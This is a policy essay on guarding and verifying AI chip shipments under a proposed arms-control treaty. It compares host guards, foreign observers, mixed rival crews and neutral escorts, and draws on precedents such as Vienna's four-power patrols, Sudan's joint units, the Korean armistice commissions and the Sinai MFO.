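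Unlike a fired missile, stolen chips can also be used and then returned. A shipment could spend three weeks in a hidden data centre and still arrive complete, and inspectors who only counted the chips would find nothing wrong. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, about 470 H100s could reach the draft's banned threshold within the INF time limit of 25 days. In practice the cheats would need many more chips, since they would lose time unpacking, installing and repacking them. Even so, the INF limit is far too generous for a domestic truck journey. With a two-day limit, the same calculation gives nearly 6,000 chips, which is many more than a typical load.

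Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for nuclear arms control, including those for missiles under INF and START, and says they detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This is encouraging, although the record would not include a violation that nobody discovered.

The best-known violation also did not involve transport. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* quotes the State Department's finding, repeated in each annual report from 2014 to 2018, that Russia had broken the ban with a new ground-launched cruise missile. The treaty's inspections, which ran for only 13 years, had ended by then. Rules for declared missiles could not have stopped Russia from building an undeclared one, and the same would be true of undeclared chips, whoever guards the convoys.

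### What foreign observers can prevent

Observers are most useful against covert diversion. At loading they can record the serial numbers and fix their own seals to the crates. They can follow in a second vehicle and carry a tracker that reports to several capitals at once. At the destination they check the seals and test some of the chips. If a ministry had swapped 20 chips in a load of 200, testing 20 at random would catch at least one fake about 89 per cent of the time. Chips installed in a monitored facility get a fuller test anyway, because dead ones won't run. The seals and the tracker would help establish where the swap took place. These measures also make diversion harder for a dishonest clerk or police officer.

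A shared record should also shorten disputes. If the receiving facility reports three chips missing, an observer who counted them at loading can say whether they were ever on the truck. Without an observer, the sender and the receiver could blame each other for weeks.

Observers can do little against armed robbers, and the police would have to protect the observers as well as the chips. If the state staged a robbery, the observers probably couldn't tell a soldier in plain clothes from a real thief, but they could note whether the guards resisted and how long reinforcements took to arrive. Guards who gave up without a fight would look suspicious, and the other parties to the treaty could demand an explanation.

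If the host openly seizes a shipment, observers can only report it, but their report could alert the other parties within minutes instead of when the load fails to arrive. The host might try to delay the news by separating the observers from the trucks, much as Iraq obstructed inspectors in 1991. A treaty could discourage this by treating the load as missing once the observers have been out of contact for, say, two hours. The host would then have a reason to keep the observers' vehicle close to the trucks and their phones working.

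### Major powers

In the United States and China, the police are strong enough to make robbery a minor worry. The serious danger is that the government itself diverts chips, but neither government is likely to let the other's troops guard ordinary chip shipments on its roads.

A treaty convoy would be a poor place for a government to steal chips for a secret data centre, because the chips are on a register and inspectors expect them at a particular building by a particular date. The government could more safely leave some chips undeclared from the start, or buy some of the many that are already unaccounted for. As inspectors find this hidden stock, though, the registered chips become a larger share of what is left to steal, so observers would matter more in the later years of a treaty than in the first months.

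A strong government can also refuse to let the cargo leave, and then there is nothing to escort. Iran, much weaker than either of those two, has done this with its enriched uranium. On 20 October 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told Pakistan's visiting army chief that Tehran would not allow nuclear material out of the country, according to The Korea Herald's *Iran security chief rejects moving enriched uranium out of country* (2026). RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reported in November that he had repeated the refusal on Lebanese television. He said Iran "will not remove a single atom" and had told Moscow so. Commentators had often named Russia as a possible destination for the uranium.

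Before American and Israeli air strikes in June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Inspectors have been unable to verify how much survived or where it is. Despite another war that began in February 2026 and a US naval blockade, Iran had still not agreed by November to ship the uranium abroad. The refusal may be a bargaining position, since Iran made it while a peace deal was still under discussion. Iran has also shipped enriched uranium abroad before, sending about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015 under that year's nuclear agreement.

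A state withdrawing from a chip treaty might refuse to hand over its chips. Disabling them in place, which the draft also allows, is probably easier to ask for, because no cargo has to cross the border and no rival gains the hardware. Inspectors would still need access to confirm that the chips were disabled.

### Cooperative transit states

Many chips would pass through countries that do not make them and are not trying to build leading AI systems. Such countries can regulate these shipments. Malaysia, for example, began requiring permits in 2025 to export or tranship powerful AI chips of American origin, after pressure from Washington to stop them from reaching China through third countries.

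Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a seizure under these rules. On 15 October 2026, customs officers inspected a shipment in the free trade zone of the country's main airport, near Kuala Lumpur. They found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, falsely declared as electric components and without the required permit. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, which would make 240 in total. Officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June, when customs seized 72 servers in the same zone.

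Foreign guards would have struggled to make these seizures, which required legal power to open the cargo, access to the shipping papers, and authority to question the Malaysian firm that had handled the shipment. The seizures are weaker evidence of how well Malaysian police would protect a convoy on the road, since nobody tried to take the servers back by force.

The public account of the case was much less thorough than the police work. Customs announced the seizure on 28 October, 13 days after the inspection, and said the servers had come from one Asian country and were bound for another. The airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, declined to say more about the chips' origin or destination because the investigation was still open. This is a normal reason, and Malaysia may have told other governments in private. Under a treaty, though, the other parties would urgently need to know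 whether the servers had been diverted from a declared facility. The nuclear convention requires states to inform other states that appear to be concerned "as soon as possible" after a theft. A chip treaty could have customs officers send the serial numbers to the Technical Body in confidence within a day, which would reveal little about the suspects.

For a transit state like this, host police and a small foreign observer team seem to be enough. The government would gain little from seizing a few hundred chips and could lose a lot if the US or China stopped trusting its ports. Bribery is more likely than seizure, and the observers' seals help guard against it.

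### Weak and divided states

The case for host guards is weakest where the government does not control the road. A militia at a checkpoint may ignore the government's consent to the shipment, and soldiers who have not been paid for months may steal a load worth millions of dollars. If the army and the interior ministry are rivals, a colonel could seize the load on orders the president does not know about. Observers could report these events but not prevent them, and they might be taken hostage.

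A weak state's forces can sometimes guard a shipment, as Syria's overland convoys of chemical weapons showed during its civil war. But planners should look at the particular road before they accept a government's assurance. They could ask who has controlled each stretch of it over the past month, and whether the guards' commander also commands the reinforcements. The police might be reliable in the capital and useless 50 kilometres outside it, so a short drive to the airport could be safe even if a journey to the coast is not. If the government cannot secure even the short drive, someone else has to guard the chips, or inspectors should see them destroyed on site.

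## Would mixed crews from rival states work?

The parties could put guards from rival states in the same convoy instead of choosing between the host's guards and foreign ones. Suppose six American and six Chinese guards travel with a load of 200 chips. The container has two locks, and each team holds the key to one. The drivers follow an agreed route, which nobody may change without the consent of both team leaders. Each team has its own radio and reports home separately. A Chinese guard who wanted to take 20 chips would need the American team's key to open the container, and would then need the Americans not to report the theft.

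### The arithmetic of joint control

Nobody has measured how often an escort would be willing to divert its own load. For illustration, suppose that each crew has a 2% chance of being willing on any one journey, that one crew's willingness tells us nothing about the other's, and that neither can act alone. Then

chance that both are willing = 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

With a single crew, 1,000 journeys would lead to about 20 diversions. With a mixed crew, they would probably lead to none.

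The price is more stoppages. If either crew can halt the trip, and each has a 2% chance of doing so because of a disputed seal or an order from home, then

chance that at least one halts it = 1 − (0.98 × 0.98) = 0.0396, or about 4%.

That makes about 40 stranded loads in 1,000 journeys, twice as many as one crew would cause. Since a parked convoy is an easy target, the rules could let either crew demand a stop but require the trucks to reach the next guarded depot first.

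The 0.04% figure comes from multiplying the two crews' chances, which is correct only if they are independent, and they may not be. The same gang could bribe both team leaders, or guards who have shared a truck for months could decide to collude. If the second crew is willing in a quarter of the cases where the first is, the chance that both are rises to 0.5%, more than 12 times as high.

The calculation also assumes that each crew can stop the other. If 30 Chinese guards travel with six Americans, the Chinese guards can take the second key, and the odds are again just the chance that the larger crew is willing. Equal numbers don't help if the police in the next town will support one side.

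| Illustrative case | Chance of losing the load | Expected losses in 1,000 journeys |
|---|---|---|
| One crew alone | 2% | 20 |
| Two independent crews that must both agree | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| Two crews, where the second agrees a quarter of the time if the first is willing | 0.5% | 5 |
| Two crews, where one is much larger or has the host's backing | 2% | 20 |

The case in the last row is less bad than it looks, because the stronger crew would have to seize the shipment openly and the weaker crew could raise the alarm.

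The assumption of independence is probably too pessimistic for a theft that a government orders. If Beijing wanted chips for a secret data centre, Washington would have strong reason to stop it. Bribery is more likely to make the two crews collude, and rotating the guards often would make bribery harder.

### Four in a jeep

Rival powers have shared armed patrols before, though none of the cases below involved guarding a cargo. The longest-running example began in Vienna in August 1945. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France each had a sector of the occupied city but controlled the inner district together. Garland (2015), a retired American master sergeant writing in a US Army bulletin, says they shared the district because the main government offices were there, and a single power controlling it could have put pressure on the Austrian authorities.

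The International Patrol put one military policeman from each power in the same vehicle, at first a jeep. The earliest crews had three members because the French did not join until late September. The men wore their own uniforms with a shared metal badge on the sleeve. One patrol worked in each of the four sectors from early afternoon until one in the morning, while a fifth stood by at headquarters.

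Command of the Vienna patrols rotated monthly among the powers, according to *Comparison of the international administration in Berlin and Vienna* (Maróti, 2017). The Americans always supplied the driver because the vehicles were theirs. The patrols supported the local police and dealt with offences by Allied personnel. In those cases, the Viennese police were forbidden to shoot. A mixed crew suited this work well because a drunken Soviet soldier would presumably take an arrest better from a Soviet policeman than from an Austrian.

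The patrols continued until September 1955, through the Berlin blockade and the Korean War, which is the best evidence that armed rivals can work together for years. But the patrols did not stop one power from acting alone. In June 1948, the Gisborne Herald (1948) reported, six Soviet soldiers walked into Vienna's police headquarters and, at pistol-point, made a British patrol and Austrian police release two drunken Soviet soldiers. The same month, British MPs asked about the Soviet arrest of Anton Marek, a senior Austrian police official. A minister replied that Marek had been concerned with a recent series of disappearances, according to Hansard (1948), the record of the British Parliament. Three years later, the Austrians were investigating five more arbitrary arrests, one of them in the jointly run district (Hansard, 1951).

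The Western powers could complain to the Allied Council, but its decisions had to be unanimous. In an August 1948 telegram published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, American officials saw little chance of concrete results from their policing proposals but planned to keep pressing for them, partly to keep the Marek case and the kidnappings in public view. The draft AI treaty's Executive Council also needs consensus. An American guard who saw Chinese colleagues break a seal could make the violation public, but the Council might never rule on it.

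### A mixed crew under one captain

The US Navy went further in 1964 and mixed the whole crew of a guided-missile destroyer, the USS *Claude V. Ricketts*. The experiment was a trial for the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet of 25 ships with eight nuclear missiles each. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson* listed West Germany, Greece, Turkey, Italy and Britain as the allies that wanted to join the trial. The Dutch were still considering it and later took part, while the Belgians declined.

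The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success* gives the details. The US Navy supplied ten officers and 164 sailors, about half the crew. No country could fill more than 40% of any department. Everyone worked in English and slept alongside the people they worked with, whatever their nationality. A typical bridge watch had an Italian officer in charge, a Dutch deputy, a German at the helm and a British boatswain's mate. There were small frictions. For example, Stars and Stripes (1964) reported that some of the foreign sailors received a few extra cents a day to make up for the drink allowance they would have had on their own ships.

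After 18 months of a mixed-crew demonstration, Navy Secretary Paul Nitze declared that men of different nations could handle a complex warship smoothly. Priest (2005), in *'In Common Cause'*, also judges the demonstration a considerable success, but sees inherent long-term disadvantages in mixed crews. NATO never built the proposed fleet.

But the seven countries were allies, and the ship remained American. The captain and second-in-command were both American, so nobody had to settle whose order to fire would count. If a foreign sailor broke the rules, the captain handled the case with the senior officer from that sailor's country. The experiment showed that people from several navies can run a ship together under one commander, but it did not test whether two hostile governments can share control of what the ship carries.

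Planners faced that problem with the nuclear fleet. According to the *Memorandum for the Record* of a February 1963 White House meeting, published by the Office of the Historian, President Kennedy approved a negotiating position that required unanimity for control of the missiles. Officials told him the plan would require changes to the American law on custody of warheads. A legislature might likewise have to change its laws before a foreign guard could hold the second key to a container of chips.

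### Sudan's units split in two

Sudan tried mixed units of recent enemies. The 2005 peace agreement that ended more than 20 years of civil war between the government in Khartoum and southern rebels created Joint Integrated Units, drawn half from the government's army and half from the southern army. Small Arms Survey's *Neither ‘joint’ nor ‘integrated’* (2008) describes a planned force of 39,600 soldiers under a board whose chair rotated between the two armies. The posts of top commander and deputy would also alternate. The units' tasks included defending the country and keeping order where they were stationed. They had joint operating procedures and a code of conduct.

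The arrangement had some modest successes. Soldiers from both sides patrolled Malakal in Land Cruisers, and a mixed group of 140 trained in mine clearance and helped to clear a railway line. But in practice each half still belonged to its old army. The two chains of command stayed separate, and most planned joint training never happened. In Malakal the two halves lived on opposite sides of the city, and only their senior officers met, occasionally. Fighting between the two halves there in November 2006 killed about 150 people.

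The unit in Abyei, a disputed oil town, had some 300 soldiers from each side, but the northern army also kept its 31st Brigade in the town. Human Rights Watch reports that after a shoot-out at a checkpoint in May 2008, fighting reached the town the next day and the joint unit quickly divided. Its northern half came under the brigade's command and fought the southern half. Within days, looters and soldiers had burned as many as half of the town's buildings. The brigade's role matters for a chip convoy because equal numbers within the unit offered no balance once one side had an army nearby.

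Another battle broke out in Malakal in February 2009. Southern soldiers surrounded the northern barracks to arrest a visiting militia leader, Gabriel Tanginya, and the two sides fought for more than six hours. More than 30 civilians and about as many soldiers died, according to a letter from Human Rights Watch to Sudan's leaders. Northern officers said that only former militiamen loyal to Tanginya had fought on their side. If they were right, choosing the guards carefully might have prevented much of the killing. The UN set up a buffer zone, and in May the two halves of the joint unit were still living apart.

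The Malakal unit split in February 2011, after the south had voted for independence. Small Arms Survey's *Former SAF Joint Integrated Unit displays its weapons* (2011) recounts that commanders ordered the unit's northern half to go north and disarm, but 784 soldiers defected to the southern army instead. Sudan Tribune reported a dispute inside the unit over whether its tanks should go north or stay. If a chip treaty collapsed while a convoy was on the road, the two crews could have a similar dispute over the chips.

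Abyei's unit was rebuilt, with poor results. An American embassy cable from December 2009, in Scoop's *Cablegate*, described it as an ineffective military force whose main merit was that its halves were less likely to fight each other than in 2008. Craze (2011) thinks the joint units sent to Abyei in 2011 made security worse in many ways.

Sudan is a harsh comparison because American and Chinese guards would be professionals with regular pay, and they would not have spent 20 years at war with each other. Better training would reduce accidents and quarrels, but it would not change which government a guard obeys once shooting starts.

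### Russians and Turks in Syria

Russia and Turkey supported opposite sides in Syria's civil war, yet their soldiers patrolled together. The patrols began after a deal halted a Turkish offensive against Kurdish fighters in October 2019. DW's *Turkey, Russia start joint patrols in northern Syria* (2019) says the patrols were meant to check that the fighters had left the border area. The first patrol used nine vehicles, including a Russian armoured personnel carrier, with drones overhead, according to Truthdig's *Joint Turkish and Russian Patrols Begin in Syrian Region*.

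In these convoys, Russian and Turkish soldiers rode in separate vehicles, unlike the mixed crews who shared a jeep in Vienna. Neither Russia nor Turkey appears to have published rules on who commanded the whole convoy or when it could open fire. Russian, Chinese and Danish-led warships also worked in parallel when they protected Syria's chemical weapons at sea.

The Turkish and Russian armies completed 344 joint patrols in northeastern Syria before suspending them in October 2023, according to ABC News' *Turkey and Russia resume joint patrols in northern Syria*. Turkey's defence ministry cited security reasons for the suspension but did not explain them. The patrols resumed in August 2024 with 24 Turkish personnel in four vehicles, about four months before the Syrian government fell.

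One weakness of the patrols was their fixed routes and timetable. Jusoor's *Why have joint Turkish-Russian Patrols in NE Syria Been Suspended?* says that the Kurdish-led forces, Turkey's enemy, got the timetable through their contacts with Russia, Turkey's partner, and moved their people out of the way. A mixed chip escort would also give two governments the departure time, and either could leak it.

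Patrols on the M4 highway in Idlib, further west, went worse. They were part of a March 2020 ceasefire that created a security corridor six kilometres deep on each side of the road. Residents blocked the first patrol with boulders and burning tyres, and armed groups laid spikes, the Middle East Institute reports. It took four months for a patrol to drive the highway from end to end, according to Al-Monitor (2020). Attacks that summer badly damaged vehicles and injured a Russian soldier, and the partners halted the patrols indefinitely, the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah reported.

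In the northeast, the partners kept up their patrols for nearly four years despite their rivalry. On the M4, their cooperation couldn't make up for a hostile population and a road that neither controlled. A chip convoy flying two countries' flags would also give opponents of either country a reason to attack it.

### Armed rivals on home soil

In Vienna and Syria, all the partners were foreigners, but on a road in Sichuan, the Chinese team would be in its own country. The Americans' rifles would be useless against Chinese forces and would give Chinese politicians a reason to reject the treaty. Chinese rifles in Texas would likewise give American politicians a reason to reject it.

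A common reply to this objection is reciprocity, in which each side accepts as many foreign guards as it sends. That would make the deal look fairer and give each government a reason to treat its visitors well. But equal numbers overall do not ensure balance on any single convoy, as Abyei showed. Equality would also be hard to define. If the United States made three times as many shipments as China, equal teams on every truck would mean three times as many foreign guards on American roads. A cap on the total would be fairer to the Americans but would leave many of their shipments without a Chinese guard.

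Unarmed crews would be easier to accept. The visitors would keep their key, seals and radio, and lose only weapons that they could not sensibly use against the host. They would depend on the host's police during a robbery, which is reasonable in the United States or China but not where militias control the roads.

### Spying along the route

Foreign guards could spy on the country they travel through. A Chinese officer on a truck in Texas could photograph military bases and power stations, record radio signals, and learn how long the police take to respond to an alarm. Intelligence agencies would almost certainly try to get their people onto the crews, and guards might try to recruit one another as spies during long stops.

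At the same White House meeting in 1963, Kennedy said he had asked for a review of whether mixed allied submarine crews could expose American reactor technology. His intelligence chief, John McCone, doubted that the danger was significant. But McCone was judging the risk from allies, and a rival's guards would deserve more suspicion.

The host could choose routes that avoid sensitive sites, but a strange detour also gives observers a clue to where those sites are. Restricting the visitors' equipment might work better. Technicians from both countries could inspect a tracker to check that it sends only its position and the state of the seals, and the visitors could leave their own phones at the border. They would still need some way to send an alarm in their own words. The host could supply a satellite phone, but then the visitors would have to trust the host not to block the call.

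Careful planning can reduce the risk of spying by visiting escorts but not eliminate it. Visitors learn much less from one fixed road between two depots than from a new route every week, although thieves can also study a fixed route more easily. Having fewer visitors would also help, since the host can watch two people more easily than a platoon.

### Who gives orders under fire?

Suppose robbers block the road and start shooting. The American team leader wants to drive on, and the Chinese team leader wants to stop and defend the trucks. Neither has authority over the other, and both may want to consult their governments first. Requiring two signatures to open a container works well because there is no hurry, but requiring both leaders to agree during an ambush could get people killed.

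The two decisions should be separate. Opening or redirecting the load would still require both teams, while one named officer would command everyone during an attack, as on the *Ricketts*. The command could rotate between journeys, as it did each month in Vienna, but it should always be clear who holds it during a journey. The officer could abuse this power, for instance by staging an attack and ordering the trucks to a "safe" warehouse full of accomplices. To prevent this, the governments could agree in advance on a short list of emergency refuges and keep both locks closed until a joint inspection.

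A mistaken shooting could do more damage than the robbery. If an American guard killed a Chinese police officer, the two governments would argue over custody of the guard, the scope of any immunity and the treaty itself. In April 1948 American military police in Vienna freed a woman from a car where Russians were holding her. The Soviet authorities said she had escaped from their zone after committing a crime, and they threatened to end all cooperation with the Americans in Austria unless the men involved were punished, according to the Gisborne Herald's *RUSSIANS THREATEN BREACH WITH U.S. FORCES IN AUSTRIA* (1948). The joint patrols continued after that dispute, so an incident does not have to end the arrangement.

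Sudan had a worse case outside the joint units. In February 2008, vehicles belonging to the northern army's 31st Brigade and the southern movement collided on a road near Abyei. Human Rights Watch reports that seven people died in the crash and the gunfight that followed. UN investigators traced the fighting to a traffic accident, but local Dinka people described it as an ambush. Trucks crash fairly often, and a crash between armed rivals can turn into a deadly gunfight that each side blames on the other.

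### Observers behind a single guard

Most of the benefit comes from having witnesses from both rivals, who don't need the weapons that cause most of these dangers. The parties could therefore have one country's police guard the convoy while unarmed Americans and Chinese observe it together. In Brazil, for example, Brazilian police would command the defence, and each observer team would have its own seals and a direct link to its government.

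A covert diversion would now need the Brazilian guards and both observer teams to cooperate. If each group had the same illustrative 2% chance of cooperating, and the three were independent, the probability would be 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 125,000. The real risk would be higher, because one bribe could influence several people and a skilled thief might fool the observers without recruiting them. But even a much higher risk would be an improvement on guards who travel alone. The observers also need not cause any extra stoppages if they can record objections but cannot halt the trucks.

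If the American and Chinese observers reported the same broken seal at the same time, both governments could probably accept the report. If their reports conflicted, investigators would at least know which part of the journey to examine.

This arrangement is weaker inside the United States or China, where one observer works for the same government as the guards. In China, the American would be the only independent witness, so the Chinese team would add little and China could save the expense. The arrangement works best in a third country whose police can secure the route. Where they cannot, armed outsiders need to protect the observers, and rival armies are poorly suited to doing so.

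## Could a neutral country supply the escorts?

Where the local police cannot secure a road, the parties could ask a third country to send armed guards. Swiss or Uruguayan soldiers on a truck in Brazil would alarm Washington and Beijing much less than each other's soldiers would. But the two governments may struggle to find a country that both would still trust after the first disputed shipment.

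A neutral country, in this sense, is one that both sides accept, that doesn't want the cargo for itself, and that can withstand pressure from either side. This is different from the legal status that Switzerland claims in wartime. A country can easily meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, a poor island state might have no use for a thousand H100s, yet give way as soon as a large trading partner threatened its exports.

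The soldiers would need permission from several governments. The rivals would name the neutral country and its task in the treaty or an annex. Each host state would admit the soldiers and their weapons through a status-of-forces agreement, and the soldiers' own government would require them to follow the mission's rules. Neutrality would not give them any extra right to use force.

A dozen soldiers from a neutral country would deter a government mainly because attacking them would mean killing or capturing citizens of a country with which it had no quarrel. That would draw a third government, and perhaps its allies, into a dispute between two rivals. Robbers don't care about these political consequences, so the guards would have to rely on rifles and armoured vehicles against them. The deterrent also doesn't work well against a government that blocks the road with tanks and waits. The treaty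 could help by treating any attack on the escort, or any detention of it, as a breach against all the parties.

### Inspectors at Korean ports

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 assigned neutral officers to check military shipments. The two sides were the American-led United Nations Command and the North Korean army with its Chinese allies. USC US-China Institute's *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration of the South Korean State* (1953) barred both sides from bringing in extra troops or weapons. Each side could replace worn-out weapons piece for piece and rotate up to 35,000 troops a month, but only through ten named ports of entry, some of them railway towns. Five were in the North and five in the South.

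The Korean armistice set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to watch incoming troops and weapons. The United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the other side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. A country counted as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in Korea, so Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified even though they were Soviet allies. The Commission started with 20 inspection teams of at least four officers each, half from each pair of countries. Ten teams were stationed at the ports, and ten mobile teams were available to investigate reports of violations elsewhere. Members had diplomatic immunity, and the two sides split the costs equally. Inspectors could look closely enough to confirm that no reinforcements were arriving, but could not examine a weapon's secret features. A similar rule would let guards count AI chips without studying their design.

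In practice the teams in the North saw very little, according to *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006). Inspectors at the railway station in Manpo had to announce their checks two hours ahead and could not see original documents. They checked about four trains a week, and the results always matched North Korea's figures exactly. In November 1953 the head of the Swedish delegation, Sven Grafström, joined an inspection of the station at Sinuiju, where the party of about 30 found many boxes of apples.

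A dispute over jet fighters showed how the Commission's membership could deadlock it. In October 1953 the United Nations Command asked for an inspection of an airfield at Uiju, where it believed North Korea had smuggled in aircraft in crates. The Polish and Czechoslovak members at first refused to send a team. When one finally went, it found no crates. The Swiss member asked for the airfield's log to learn whether the fighters there had arrived before the armistice, but the base commander would not show it. The Czechoslovaks wanted to report that the planes had been there during the war, the Swedes and Swiss disagreed, and the Commission sent no report.

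The South was more open at first, although Grafström thought the United Nations Command was careless with its reports. From April 1954, inspectors there faced restrictions like those in the North. South Korea's government had never regarded the Commission as neutral, and around New Year 1955 its police chief encouraged the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave because he could not guarantee their safety. James Lee, a former adviser to the Command whom Jonsson cites, accused those members of vetoing inspections in the North and collecting intelligence in the South. The North accused the Command of breaking the armistice.

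On 31 May 1956 the Command announced that it was suspending inspections in the South, and blamed northern violations and obstruction by the Poles and Czechoslovaks. The armistice required both sides to agree to any change, but the Commission still pulled all its port teams back to the demilitarized zone in June. Its secretariat had four hours to act after the final notice. The Swiss delegation shrank from 96 people to 14 in one day. In June 1957 the Command also suspended the ban on new weapons, a month after the American secretary of state announced plans to bring nuclear warheads to South Korea.

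The American scholar Fred Iklé judged the Commission "worse than useless" to the United States, because it could not stop the North's build-up but inhibited the American response. Jonsson thinks it still contributed significantly to peace by staying in place. But it failed as a way to check shipments, because each side had chosen countries friendly to it and nobody could break a tie. For a chip escort, both rivals should have to approve every country, instead of each nominating half.

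Inspectors also covered too few ports. Lee saw strong evidence that the North had brought weapons in elsewhere, and Grafström thought that effective control would take at least a hundred inspection sites. Escorts have an easier task because they stay with one load from departure to arrival, so nobody can show them an empty station. But they would also miss any chips that never appeared on the register.

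### Indian soldiers and 22,604 prisoners

The same armistice produced a better precedent for armed guards. More than 22,000 captured Chinese and North Korean soldiers did not want to go home, and a separate Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission took custody of them while officials from their own side tried to change their minds. The commission had the same four members plus India, which chaired it, could break ties, and supplied all the troops. United Nations Command's *The Korean Question* (1954) puts the Custodian Force India at about 6,000 men.

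The force had trouble even reaching its post. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, thought the Indians were pro-communist and refused to let them cross the country by train, an Indian veteran recalls in Korean War Memorials' *India*. The United Nations Command brought them by ship to the waters off Inchon and flew them by helicopter to the demilitarized zone. South Korea had not signed the armistice, but the Command had enough power there to work around Rhee. Washington and Beijing could not work around Brazil in the same way if it refused to admit an escort they had chosen.

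The United Nations Command handed over the prisoners from 10 to 23 September 1953. Some prisoners threw stones and rushed at observers from the communist side. The Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission's *The Korean Question* (1954) says the Indian soldiers were unarmed when they received the prisoners and did not need to use force. The Command wanted the observers gone, but the Commission ruled unanimously that both sides had a right to watch. It then asked both to waive that right. The Command agreed and the communist side refused, so the Indians limited the number of observers and kept them at a distance.

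The Indians had less control inside the camps. The Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission found that organised groups of prisoners were using force to stop others from choosing to go home. It voted down a Czechoslovak proposal to break up these groups. An annex to its interim report describes nine suspected murders of prisoners by other prisoners in the southern camp. Both sides complained about the Commission's work. The Command thought a leaflet for the prisoners leaned towards repatriation, while the communist side said that American agents were running the camps. When the Commission adopted its interim report, the Swedes and Swiss abstained and wrote their own.

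India's custody of the prisoners was to end after 120 days. The communist side wanted the Indians to hold them longer, while the Command insisted that the Commission declare them free on 23 January 1954. India instead began returning them to the Command on 20 January. The Command treated them as civilians from the 23rd, and the last Indian troops left Korea within a month. In his *Message to Prime Minister Nehru Commending the Indian Custodial Forces in Korea*, published by the American Presidency Project, President Eisenhower wrote that no military unit in recent years had taken on "a more delicate and demanding peacetime mission".

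India finished the job, although it annoyed both sides. It had one chain of command, a deadline, and a narrow strip of land to work in, and a chip escort could have the first two. But India had no use for the prisoners, whereas many governments would like to keep a shipment of AI chips.

### The force in Sinai

The 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel called for UN troops in the Sinai Peninsula, but the Security Council could not agree to send them. President Carter had promised that the United States would arrange a substitute if that happened, according to *Origins*, by the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO). The MFO became that substitute. It began work in April 1982 and is still there.

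The MFO's founding Protocol (1981) allows up to 2,000 infantry in three battalions, along with observers, aircraft and a coastal patrol. The troops carry standard peacekeeping weapons. Under Britain's agreement with the force (FCDO, 1982), British soldiers would bring their "normally assigned individual weapons". The force supervises limits on military deployments and must use its best efforts to prevent violations. It reports a confirmed violation to both governments within 24 hours, and the government responsible then has 48 hours to correct it.

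Several clauses would suit a chip escort almost as they stand:

- Egypt and Israel jointly agree on which countries may send troops.
- A soldier who commits a crime faces trial only in his own country.
- Military police who detain a local person hand him over to the local police immediately.
- Contributing countries promise not to withdraw their contingents without adequate notice.

The trial clause would have spared the Italian marines of the *Enrica Lexie* most of their years in India. The Protocol also makes the force hard to expel. Under the peace treaty, removing the UN troops would normally have needed a Security Council vote with all five permanent members in favour. Under the Protocol, Egypt and Israel must instead agree to the removal through the treaty's own amendment procedure.

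The force is not neutral in the everyday sense, because the United States, Israel's closest ally, supplies troops and has pledged a third of the annual operating costs. According to the MFO, fourteen countries now contribute personnel, including Fiji, Serbia and Uruguay. Egypt and Israel accept the arrangement because both want to avoid another war, and that shared interest has probably mattered more than the contributors' neutrality.

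Jihadist groups in Sinai had no such interest and attacked the force directly in the years after 2013. *Steadfast Vision, Flexible Implementation* (2016), published by the Israeli research institute INSS, describes how the force gave up ten outposts in the first half of 2016, moved its headquarters and most of its soldiers south, and proposed replacing some posts with remote equipment. It had already shrunk from about 2,700 soldiers in the early 1980s to 1,700 in 2015. INSS says the UN force in the Golan Heights collapsed under similar threats, and credits the steady support of Egypt, Israel and the United States for the difference. Chip escorts could not pull back in the same way, because soldiers can watch a hilltop by camera after leaving it but would lose the load if they left a truck.

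### A mandate that ran out in Hebron

The Temporary International Presence in Hebron depended more heavily on one government's goodwill. Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization agreed on the mission in January 1997 to make Palestinians in the divided West Bank city feel more secure. Norway, Italy, Turkey, Sweden and Switzerland were supplying the observers when the mission ended, the German Federal Foreign Office says. The observers were unarmed, and they could monitor and report but not intervene.

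The parties had to renew the mandate every six months. On 28 January 2019 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that he would not renew it, and the mission ended three days later after 22 years. He said that the force "acts against us", DW reported. A month earlier the newspaper Haaretz had described a confidential report in which the mission accused Israel of regularly breaking international law in Hebron. Sharvit Baruch and Zur (2019), in *The Temporary International Presence in Hebron (TIPH)*, note that the agreement permitted Netanyahu's decision, and cite pressure from the city's Jewish residents and the coming election as likely reasons for it. The Palestinians asked the United Nations for a permanent force instead, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Amid rising violence, Palestinians ask UN to replace observer force*.

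Israel was able to end the observer mission without attacking anyone or breaking a treaty, so neither the observers' nationality nor the number of governments behind them protected it. A neutral chip escort with a six-month mandate would have the same weakness, and the host could end it over a critical report. The Sinai rule, under which neither party can end the mission alone, is much safer.

A host can also delay a force's arrival. *About 500 International Stabilisation Force troops could be sent to Gaza* (AlTaher, 2026) reported on 4 December that Israel would let peacekeepers into Gaza, more than a year after the mission was approved. A similar delay would exceed the draft AI treaty's 120-day deadline for consolidation, so the escort's entry permits should be ready before the treaty takes effect.

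### Who could be neutral about chips?

Far fewer countries are indifferent to AI chips than were indifferent to which weapons entered Korea, because the chips are useful to hospitals and banks as well as armies. The ratings below are rough judgments, and a new alliance or trade deal could change the answer.

| Type of country | Alliances | Trade dependence | Wish for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
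| Traditional neutral, such as Switzerland | No military alliance, but close to the West | Mostly on Europe and the United States | Moderate |
| Large non-aligned state, such as India or Brazil | No military alliance with either power | On both, with a large home market as a cushion | High in India, lower in Brazil |
| Transit hub, such as Singapore or the United Arab Emirates | Close military ties with the United States | Heavy, on both | High |
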